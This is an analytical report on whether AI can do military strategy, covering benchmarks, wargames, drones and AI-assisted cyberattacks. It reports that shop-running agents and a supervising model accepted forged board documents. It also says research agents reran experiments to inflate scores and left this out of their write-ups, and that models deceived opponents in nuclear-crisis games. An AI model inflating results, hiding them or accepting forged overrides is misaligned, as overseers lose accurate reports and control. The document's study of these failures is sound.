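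The Wall Street Journal tried a newer version in its newsroom late that year, with a second AI model supervising the first. Reporters got the model running the shop to give away its stock, and both models accepted forged documents showing that the board had suspended the supervisor's authority. A hostile army might send the river fleet forged orders, which would work the same way. A human shopkeeper could also fall for a forgery, but probably not while surrounded by customers openly trying to get free snacks.

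In the newest test, AI agents ran 15 real businesses for 77 hours and every business lost money, according to a December 2026 report by Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal's article. The result is hard to interpret because most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days. Tests that last for months are more informative.

### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested how consistently models answer 544 questions that people find easy but that some model had previously got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

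Small error rates compound quickly. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it will get five in a row right about 86% of the time and fifty in a row about 22% of the time. A campaign involves far more than fifty easy judgements, although a commander can notice and correct many mistakes before they do much harm.

The researchers selected questions that had caused trouble before, so the scores understate how well models do on easy questions in general. This selection also makes the test more like war, where an enemy chooses the problems a system faces. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. At the river, a model could reason correctly about smuggling and still fail because it misread how low the boats sat in the water.

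### Work without an answer key

In research, as in strategy, nobody can check a choice of direction straight away. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had not seen the researchers' paper, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

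Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method also slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning identified this as a way to inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns.

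Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed to match the human paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. Fable 5.1 began to implement the published method but gave up after several bad results. People also abandon good plans after early setbacks, but Fable 5.1 had good reason to believe that this one worked.

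The inflated reports are a serious weakness for command. A fleet's planner depends on reports of how many trucks the drones destroyed and how much fuel is left. If the software that writes those reports is also rewarded for good results, it may learn to inflate the figures, and the next plan will be based on false numbers. Human officers have inflated their reports in many wars. An army can send someone else to count the trucks, but a fleet without people would need built-in independent checks.

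Models do far better when the measure of success is clear. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already existed for these behaviours, so an agent could propose a method, train the model for about half an hour, check the score and try again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

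The difference between the two studies probably comes from how quickly and reliably an agent can find out whether it is doing well. This feedback also affects training. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Feedback in a war is slow and ambiguous, and nobody can rerun the war.

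Several other tests of complete pieces of work put the best models somewhere between these two results:

- On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, the success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*.
- Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the organisation's own regular work, including graphic design and planning research. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average.
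- In a November 2026 test with 25 machine-learning research problems, agents had 12 hours to devise their own experiments and their own measures of success. All five models fell short of the target, as Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports.

### Which gaps are closing

The best models can handle a wide range of tasks but still aren't dependable at strategy. Some of their weaknesses are disappearing much faster than others. Memory within a single task has improved most. After a year of improvements to models and harnesses, they are also good at exploring small, unfamiliar settings and forming a plan when nobody is working against them.

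Judgement is improving more slowly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models also remained worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found a substantial advance on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

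Resistance to manipulation is the hardest to judge. The clearest failures, in the shops and in Diplomacy, involve models from 2025, and progress is fast enough that newer models may well spot a forged board document. But high scores on ordinary benchmarks are little reassurance, because those benchmarks rarely include anyone who studies a model for weeks to find a way to cheat it. A fair test would give skilled people money and time to defeat a model that was running something for months, and would let both sides adapt.

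These results are compatible with the third premise of the 2013 argument, that robust strategy needs general intelligence. Models that can't reliably judge a research direction or keep to a decision about discounts fall short of general intelligence, so if the premise is true, we should expect them to be weak at strategy. The results do count against the idea that strategic skill comes automatically with wide knowledge, since the model that ran the shop sold cubes at a loss even though it could have written a competent essay on pricing.

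If a model became a dependable strategist while still clearly worse than people at much other cognitive work, that would be strong evidence against the premise that strategic ability requires general AI. This could happen, because developers can train a model heavily on contests and simulated campaigns, and commanding a fleet at sea doesn't require the ability to grade philosophical arguments.

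## How have AI systems done at military planning and wargames?

AI systems can draft military plans much faster than officers can, and reviewers have sometimes rated these plans as highly as officers' plans. There is far less evidence about how they would do against an enemy who responds. General-purpose models have also played national leaders in simulated crises, where they bluffed and made predictions about their opponents, but those opponents were usually other models.

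### A narrow planner that matched human staffs

When an army commander has a rough idea for an operation, a few officers turn it into a timetable for every unit. For a US division of 12,000 soldiers, this takes three or four people between two and eight hours. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, describe CADET, a program they developed around the turn of the century to do this work:

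1. An officer enters between 2 and 20 high-level tasks, such as an attack along a certain route, with an estimate of what the enemy will do.
2. CADET uses rules taken from military experts to break some of these into 10 to 20 smaller tasks.
3. It gives each new task a unit, a time and a route, and estimates losses and the use of fuel and ammunition.
4. Where the enemy could interfere, it adds a likely reaction and a response to that reaction.
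5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the plan is complete, with up to 500 actions.

Suppose one unit has to pass through another's positions on its way to attack, which exposes both to artillery. CADET looks for enemy guns within range, adds an enemy bombardment to the plan, then schedules scouts to find the guns and friendly artillery to fire back. It stops there because the developers found that looking further ahead added detail without making the plan more useful. The whole process took about 20 seconds on a laptop.

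To test CADET, Kott and colleagues took five scenarios from Army exercises, along with the plans that human staffs had written for them. A retired officer edited CADET's plans, changing or deleting no more than 3% of the entries. Nine officers then graded plans without knowing who or what had produced them. To disguise the plans' origins, the researchers had added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's and tidied up some of the human ones. On a ten-point scale, the human plans averaged 4.4 and CADET's 4.2, but the grades varied so much between officers that the test could easily have missed a real difference of a whole point. A human plan had taken about 16 hours of work and a CADET plan less than half an hour.

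Kott and colleagues acknowledge that CADET relied on the user to choose a strategy, and it left many other problems for the user to solve. If a unit could not arrive on time, for example, CADET marked the conflict and carried on, and an officer would find a way round it or accept the risk. No one tested the graded plans against an opponent. Kott and colleagues note that CADET might predict a reaction that no intelligent enemy would choose, which would make much of the plan wrong.

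Working out the details of a plan therefore doesn't need general intelligence, at least when a person supplies the idea and checks the result. In the river example, a program like CADET could schedule the drone fleet's flights and fuel for an attack on the depot, but a person would have to decide that the depot was worth attacking.

### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested almost the opposite skill, choosing a strategy without working out the details. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played two-player games in which each player led a fictional nuclear power loosely based on one of the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

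On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a real action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the simulation replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

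Some games had a deadline, and this changed who won:

| Model | All games | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 (67%) | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 (33%) | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The overall ranking could be luck, since a player no better than its opponents would win at least 8 games out of 12 about 19% of the time. The reversal is harder to attribute to luck. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall among its eight deadline games only about 3% of the time. But the deadline games also used different crises, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

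The models deceived each other in ways a human strategist would recognise. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but when it took more serious actions, it usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large set of nuclear strikes on the last turn, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

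The models often predicted each other well, but made some of their worst errors when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weak resolve, and GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another, Gemini wrote that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. Language models were similarly slow to revise their conclusions in the tests of abduction.

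The models' deception and reasoning about opponents were less spontaneous than Payne says, because the instructions required each model to assess its opponent every turn and gave it separate boxes for what it announced and what it did. Many of the assessments were accurate, which is better evidence of skill.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions of some kind, including accommodation and withdrawal, and no model ever chose one, however badly it was losing. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules also help explain the results, because whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. A simple program that always escalated slightly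 beyond its opponent's last move might also have done well, but Payne did not include one for comparison.

All the players were models, so the games are evidence that models can behave strategically, but not that they do so better than people. The games also left out most of what a commander does, such as finding fuel, reading unclear photographs and deciding which of two reports to believe.

### Would a model give the same order twice?

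Earlier studies had also found models quick to escalate. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. According to Payne, they also failed to allow for meaningful differences between opponents. The newer models in his games allowed for such differences at least some of the time.

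*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test, with eight models and 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied which country was making the decision and asked every question five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. All five answers were the same for only 43% of these questions.

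Nothing suggests that the variation here served a strategic purpose, though some unpredictability is useful against an opponent. Irrelevant details of presentation can also affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's games were all in English, and some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

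The 43% figure may make the models look worse than they are, because Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows random variation and didn't measure how often human experts would change their own answers. But unexplained reversals still matter for a fleet's planner, because its decisions are connected. If it reverses one for no reason, the drones may already be halfway to the bridge when it redirects them to the depot.

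### Trials with staff officers

In a series of experiments called DASH, the US Air Force has compared how well people and machines produce "courses of action", the military term for candidate plans. In the second experiment, in 2025, software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human teams, with similar accuracy, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A general warned that people would still have to check whether all the plans were viable (Breaking Defense, 2025).

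The problems in the third experiment, in September 2025, included moving aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97%.

This comparison favours the machines in several ways. It sets the best of several systems against the typical human result. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that most participants knew air operations but had to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of briefing papers to absorb and one hour to work. The company behind the best system had reworked all the briefing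 data into a form its software could use. Generating options is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for making an executable plan, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Even so, machines probably do have an advantage on unfamiliar problems with too much to read, which real staffs also face. The gap between 48% and 97% is large, and the officer in charge said that people forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best systems retained all of them.

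The US Army War College had less encouraging results in experiments with Army staff officers. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that language models were unreliable at calculation, geography and long-term memory. Engineers can fix much of this by giving a model better ways to store notes and connecting it to other software, such as a route planner like CADET's.

Wilcox and Metcalf also describe an exercise in July 2025 in which a team used a planning assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The assistant's first plan looked sound but needed resources the team did not have. The players did not notice until half an hour into the game, and even then one of them deferred to the software, saying "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Human oversight is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since people may stop checking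 the machine's work.

In another exercise that month, students had to respond to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor the model mentioned Taiwan, and it took an experienced instructor to notice the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. But the model's training data must have included a great deal about China and Taiwan, so the model more likely failed, as the students did, to identify Taiwan as relevant. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from the two exercises anecdotal.

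### Plausible plans, good plans and changing plans

A *plausible* plan for the river fleet sends drones with enough fuel, in a sensible order, to targets they can reach. A *good* plan is also likely to stop the supplies with acceptable losses, even if the enemy responds well. *Adapting* means noticing that the supplies have moved to fishing boats and changing the plan in time.

Most of the results above concern whether plans were plausible. Officers graded CADET's plans on paper, and the percentages from the Air Force experiment show how many options were viable, not how many would have defeated an opponent. A plan can pass both tests even if it is exactly what the enemy expects.

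Some newer systems try to measure whether a plan is good. The system in *IFPV* (2026) drafts operational plans, runs them in a simulation against an adversary and uses the measured results to improve them. But *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that most evaluations rely on tactical success, and that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground can reproduce the mistakes of wars of attrition. Sinking a civilian ferry might count as a success by such a measure.

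A plan's success rate also depends on how strong the simulated enemy is. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, generated plans for 50 artificial scenarios and scored them in a simple model of combat. The plans won 92% of the time when the enemy made a single random reply, but 82% when it could choose the best of eight random replies. A real enemy would do far better than pick from eight random replies, so even 82% is probably too high. The test used simple programs and no language model, so it didn't measure how well current models plan.

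Human planning has the same weakness. Black and Darken (2024), at the US Naval Postgraduate School, write that analysis of military plans concentrates on one's own side and gives little attention to how an adversary with different aims might react. AI may help by playing the enemy. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes officers reviewing an AI-generated enemy reaction in November 2025. This is useful for training, but a person who checks each enemy move before it is used also removes the surprises.

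There is least evidence about how well AI systems adapt to an enemy. In the tests of CADET and of Vidra and colleagues' plans, the planner finished before the enemy took any real action. The models Payne tested had to respond over many turns, and they often failed to adapt when an opponent broke its usual pattern. All of them chose from a fixed list of 30 actions, though, so an opponent could not invent a new one.

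### What would count as a fair test of command?

In a fair test, an AI system and an experienced human staff would command equal forces against each other for weeks, then swap sides and play again. Both would keep their forces supplied and work from late, incomplete and sometimes false reports. Each side could try anything the real world allows, including forged orders and false truces. The human staff would get time to study the system beforehand, as the attackers of the Go program KataGo did. The system could learn between games but could not get help from its engineers. The side that came closer to its political aims would win, regardless of casualties.

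Such a test needs umpires, because no rulebook covers everything that two inventive sides might try. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how consistently AI umpires rule. He had them rule again on 378 player actions from nine games, with the same dice rolls. When an umpire could set the difficulty of an action freely, 14% to 16% of the outcomes changed. When it could only adjust a figure from a rulebook, 3% to 6% changed. A strict rulebook therefore makes a wargame more repeatable, but also more like a closed domain, where narrow programs already do well. Epstein did not measure whether the rulings were correct, and he did not test human umpires.

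A test would also need many games. Distinguishing a system that wins 60% of its games from one that only equals its opponents takes about 200 games, and no general staff will play 200 campaigns that each last several weeks. About 20 games would be enough to detect a system that wins 80%. A practical test could therefore identify a system that is clearly better than human commanders, but not one that is slightly better or worse.

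To test the claim that strategy needs general intelligence, the organisers would also have to enter a narrow system, perhaps one trained by self-play in the best available simulator. If it stayed competitive through months of surprises, the claim would be false. If it won the routine battles but did badly whenever the enemy did something the simulator didn't cover, while a general-purpose model coped, the claim would be much stronger. If both lost, the question would remain open.

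None of the experiments described above comes close to this. China's armed forces have pitted people against machines in computerised wargames, and Black and Darken describe two Chinese systems, AlphaWar and Mozi, that grew out of commercial strategy games or the programs that mastered them. But computerised wargames are closed domains too, and Black and Darken regard winning one as just the first step towards giving commanders useful advice. Scale AI, which sells planning software to the US military, writes that military AI pilot projects have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide the technology's adoption. Armed forces may have run stricter tests in secret. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that several countries are developing automated planners but that security rules make it hard for outsiders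 to judge how well they work.

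## How much can autonomous systems do without strategic ability?

Engineers can build useful and dangerous machines without general intelligence, even if strategy requires it. Armies already use machines that follow and hit targets by themselves, though no test has yet shown an AI system commanding a whole campaign well.

People can make the strategic decisions and leave the tactics to machines. Designers can also simplify a task until a narrow system is good enough. For example, the river fleet might only have to attack trucks on a stretch of road that no civilians use. Or an army can accept clumsy machines, if they are cheap, and send many of them.

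### Slow decisions for people, fast ones for machines

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that competition will push people to hand tactical decisions to machines but give them little reason to hand over strategic ones. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so waiting for a person to approve each shot could lose the ship. Strategic plans run for months or years, which gives leaders time to compare alternatives. Drexler argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions could just as well suggest several excellent options and let people choose.

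People can prepare for a sudden crisis by deliberating slowly, in advance, about how to act quickly. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which includes swift retaliation. A leader in a hurry could also choose by instinct from a list of good options. Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority, because giving up more of it would bring increasing risks and diminishing benefits.

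In the morning, a general at the river might see three plans, one each for attacking the depot, the bridge and the boats, with the likely losses for each. She picks one, and the drones carry it out until evening.

This arrangement keeps a person in charge, but the software still needs strategic ability. To suggest excellent options reliably, it must work out what the enemy will do and which targets matter, which is most of a strategist's job. If robust strategy requires general intelligence, the software needs that too. It can do without strategic ability only when people think of the options themselves, as the officers who used the planning program CADET did.

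### Many services instead of one mind

Drexler also argues that machines could together have very broad abilities without any one of them being a general agent. He calls this "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Services can also use one another.

Large organisations already rely on specialists who know little of each other's subjects. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers who trained separately, and the people who coordinate them need only some of their knowledge. Drexler found the same pattern in a 2017 translation system. One component learned to send pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, which came to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning them.

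Something has to match tasks to services. Drexler suggests describing both as vectors, or lists of numbers, and using training to place each service near the tasks it does well. To compare two vectors of length 1, a computer multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. A total of 1 means a perfect match, and a total near 0 means the two are unrelated. Here is an invented example with only two numbers per vector:

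| | Vector | Match with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Task: count the boats in a photograph | (0.8, 0.6) | |
| Image-recognition service | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Fuel-scheduling service | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 |

The task goes to the image-recognition service. Vectors in real systems can contain thousands of numbers. Drexler cites a method that finds the closest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a service that builds new services.

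Drexler writes that a system which could keep adding services without limit, including long-term planning, would itself be general AI, so he doesn't offer his proposal as a way to avoid general intelligence. He rejects the assumption that general intelligence must take the form of one agent. His argument is therefore compatible with the claim that strategy is AI-complete, but the strategist could be a group of systems working together rather than a single agent.

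The main objection is that something must still combine the parts. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argues that combining specialised modules to perform well on new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. An overseer in charge of many services might also have to follow complex plans throughout their duration. In the river fleet, one service could count boats, another forecast the weather and a third schedule fuel. Matching would send each question to the right service, but someone must first think to ask why the fishing boats sit so low in the water.

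Drexler could answer that the overseer can also consist of services, perhaps with one proposing explanations and another checking them. Ngo anticipates this reply and says they would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one. He doubts it, because many tasks are hard to divide. For example, writing his essay required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. A campaign plan seems similar, since a discovery about the boats can change the fuel schedule, the choice of targets and the reserve all at once.

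Ngo also expected that services needing similar abilities would be cheaper to merge. Later developments support this, since companies now train one general-purpose model and adapt it to many jobs instead of building a new system for each. Drexler was right that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services, which Jack Clark, in Import AI (2026), credits him with foreseeing before ChatGPT. Many current products combine the two ideas by having a general-purpose model divide up a job and pass the parts to other models or to ordinary software. The part that integrates the work is usually the most general, which is consistent with Ngo's objection.

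### Drones that fly the last stretch

In Ukraine, people still do most of the integrating. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis, a small attack drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. A pilot flies it towards the enemy by remote control, picks a target on a video screen and waits for a signal that the drone has locked on. The pilot then lets go of the control stick, and an onboard computer steers the drone for up to the last 500 metres. The drone is then hard to jam because it no longer needs radio instructions.

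The computer runs a neural network trained on combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the company that makes the drone, told NPR that such systems are "just sort of calculators". He has a commercial reason to make them sound harmless, but the description fits this system, because following a truck doesn't require understanding why the truck is there.

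Other systems leave more to the software. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, describes a swarm that the company Auterion demonstrated on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) covers a test in Oklahoma by Shield AI, another American company, in which one large drone relayed messages to smaller, faster ones. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports on a Swedish drone that went further and chose what to attack.

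| System | What people decided | What the software decided |
|---|---|---|
| Lupynis | Where to fly and which target to hit | How to steer over the last 500 metres |
| Auterion's swarm | Which tank to hit, and where each of five drones should strike it | How to fly the last 200 metres and follow the tank if it moved |
| Shield AI's test | The general mission plan | Routes, and which drone took which target |
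| Swedish drone | The map it relied on | Which target to strike |

Of the systems in this table, only the Lupynis has a combat record. Auterion's target was a Cold War-era British tank at the far end of a cornfield, and no one was shooting at the drones. The account of the Oklahoma test comes from the company that sells the software. Reassigning targets in flight is a tactical decision, but people had written the plan that set the drones' mission.

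Drones may already have killed people without an operator choosing the target. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist about a trial some two years earlier in which drones found and attacked targets by themselves after launch. The only evidence is his account. If it is accurate, the drones had lethal autonomy, but people still decided where and when to release them.

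Lethal autonomy also predates recent AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that weapons that choose their own final target have existed for decades. One is the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar transmissions. Its designers made the problem simple by choosing a kind of target that emits a signal the weapon can follow.

Simplifying gets harder when the target can hide. Wood and colleagues discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software learned from more than 800,000 images. That is only about nine hours of footage at the speed of a cinema film, and they ask whether it is enough. The comparison somewhat understates the variety in the data, because well-chosen still images differ far more than neighbouring frames of a film. But an enemy would look for what the images left out, such as a tank under a new kind of netting.

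*The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) describes weapons completely beyond human control as still largely "a conceptual possibility". In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) agrees that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years. She fears that the advantages of autonomy will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and harm to civilians. The drones would not need to be good at strategy for any of this to happen.

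Some Ukrainian leaders expect software to take over part of the integration too. In AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), a senior official predicts that separate AI systems will join into networks that speed up battlefield decisions. NPR reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that software might be leading such decisions by 2027. A network that passes on sightings and assigns drones to them would still be making only tactical decisions. It would begin to make strategic ones if it also decided which part of the front to weaken so that another could attack.

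### Fighter aircraft and uncrewed wingmen

Air forces are trying to give machines whole missions. Wood and colleagues use "full mission autonomy" to describe a system that receives a broad goal and works out its own plan of attack. Two uncrewed aircraft, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma, are meant to handle many of the tasks in such a mission, which can include navigation, finding targets and assessing the damage afterwards. Air forces mostly plan to fly these aircraft as wingmen, with a human commander in the air deciding where several of them go and what they try to achieve.

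AI has also flown a crewed fighter, in a test by the German company Helsing. Its Centaur software controlled a Saab Gripen E in simulated combat against another Gripen flown by a human, while a pilot on board supervised. According to Saab's June 2025 announcement, the software cued this pilot to fire. People had chosen the opponent, the airspace and the purpose of the flight, so Centaur only had to win the engagement.

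Air combat suits a narrow system because engineers understand aerodynamics and missile ranges well enough to simulate them accurately, and the sky contains few bystanders. Helsing says its Centaur software can gain decades of virtual experience in 24 hours, which is possible because many simulated fights can run at once. Game-playing programs became strong the same way, and Centaur probably shares their weakness against anything the simulator leaves out.

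The division between human strategy and machine tactics may be hard to keep. A commander with two wingmen can consider each attack, but with twenty wingmen who each need a decision once a minute, she has three seconds per decision. Wood and colleagues expect people to start treating the human as a bottleneck and to press for less human input. The commander might first stop approving individual shots, then stop choosing targets, and later stop choosing which enemy group to fight. By then the machines would be choosing which engagements to seek, which is part of strategy.

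Drexler's argument about speed doesn't fully answer this, because it assumes that strategic choices are slow. Many are, but a choice about reserves can become urgent during a battle. An air force could leave such choices to people and accept some delay, but it is hard to predict whether it would do so against an enemy that had automated them.

### Numbers instead of skill

Cheap machines can succeed without much skill if their owner can afford to lose most of them. If five drones each have a 40% chance of hitting a target, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

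Drones with the same software don't fail independently, however. Suppose the enemy has a new camouflage net that defeats every drone on one day in five, and that each drone has a 50% chance on the other days. A single drone still succeeds 40% of the time overall, but adding more helps much less:

| Drones sent | At least one hit, independent failures | At least one hit, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
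| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 78% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 80% |

Adding drones never raises the last column above 80%, and a clever enemy would use the net every day. More drones make up for bad luck and poor aim, but an army needs different kinds of machines or quick repairs to make up for a weakness they all share.

Numbers help even more in cyberattacks, where attackers lose little when an attempt fails. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose about thirty target organisations. The group then used Anthropic's model Claude for 80% to 90% of the work, by the company's estimate, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got into a few of the targets.

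The model's output sometimes included login details that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so people had to check it. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False reports like these would also trouble a fleet's planner, but they did much less harm here because the attackers could move on to another target.

By late 2026 such attacks had become common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised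 access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many people suspect that AI contributed to the increase.

In *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, Poda (2026) writes that Anthropic's latest report found Russian operators handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. A workflow is still a job that someone has set, so the operators can leave every step to an agent while deciding for themselves whom to spy on and what to do with the results.

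Cyberattacks come closer to operational autonomy than airborne systems do, because a program needs no fuel or airstrips. But it needs computers and often access to a model, which the model's owner can cut off, as Anthropic did when it banned the attackers' accounts. The British centre noted that attackers were also using cheap open models, which anyone can run on their own machines. An agent running on such a model would depend less on outsiders, although defenders would still find and fix the weaknesses it relied on. To last for months, it would have to keep finding new weaknesses and choose which targets were worth the risk of discovery.

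### What driverless cars do when the road is closed

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because they constantly make life-and-death decisions but hardly ever face an enemy. Waymo, the largest American operator, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported the analysis in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), along with some events that reflect much less well on the company.

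On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

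A system can have an excellent crash record and still fail at a roadblock, because the record mostly reflects ordinary driving. Most people understand that they should stay behind patrol cars spread across a freeway, even if they have never seen it done. A driving system may have learned to pass slow vehicles when there is a gap, but have seen too few examples of this exception to learn it. On the road, these situations are rare enough that self-driving cars remain much safer than human drivers overall.

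Waymo responded with a strategic decision made by people, who took the cars off the freeways and left them the simpler driving they already did well. A military fleet could also withdraw from areas it couldn't handle, but the enemy would then control them. An opponent could also deliberately create situations the fleet couldn't handle. In 2023 the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel discovered that putting a traffic cone on a driverless car's bonnet would immobilise it.

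### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most of the drones and aircraft described above use narrow software. Azhnyuk told NPR that the AI in his drones is very different from the kind that powers Claude. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fell out over whether general-purpose models should control weapons too.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). In a February statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced models were not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. But he also said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that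 Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

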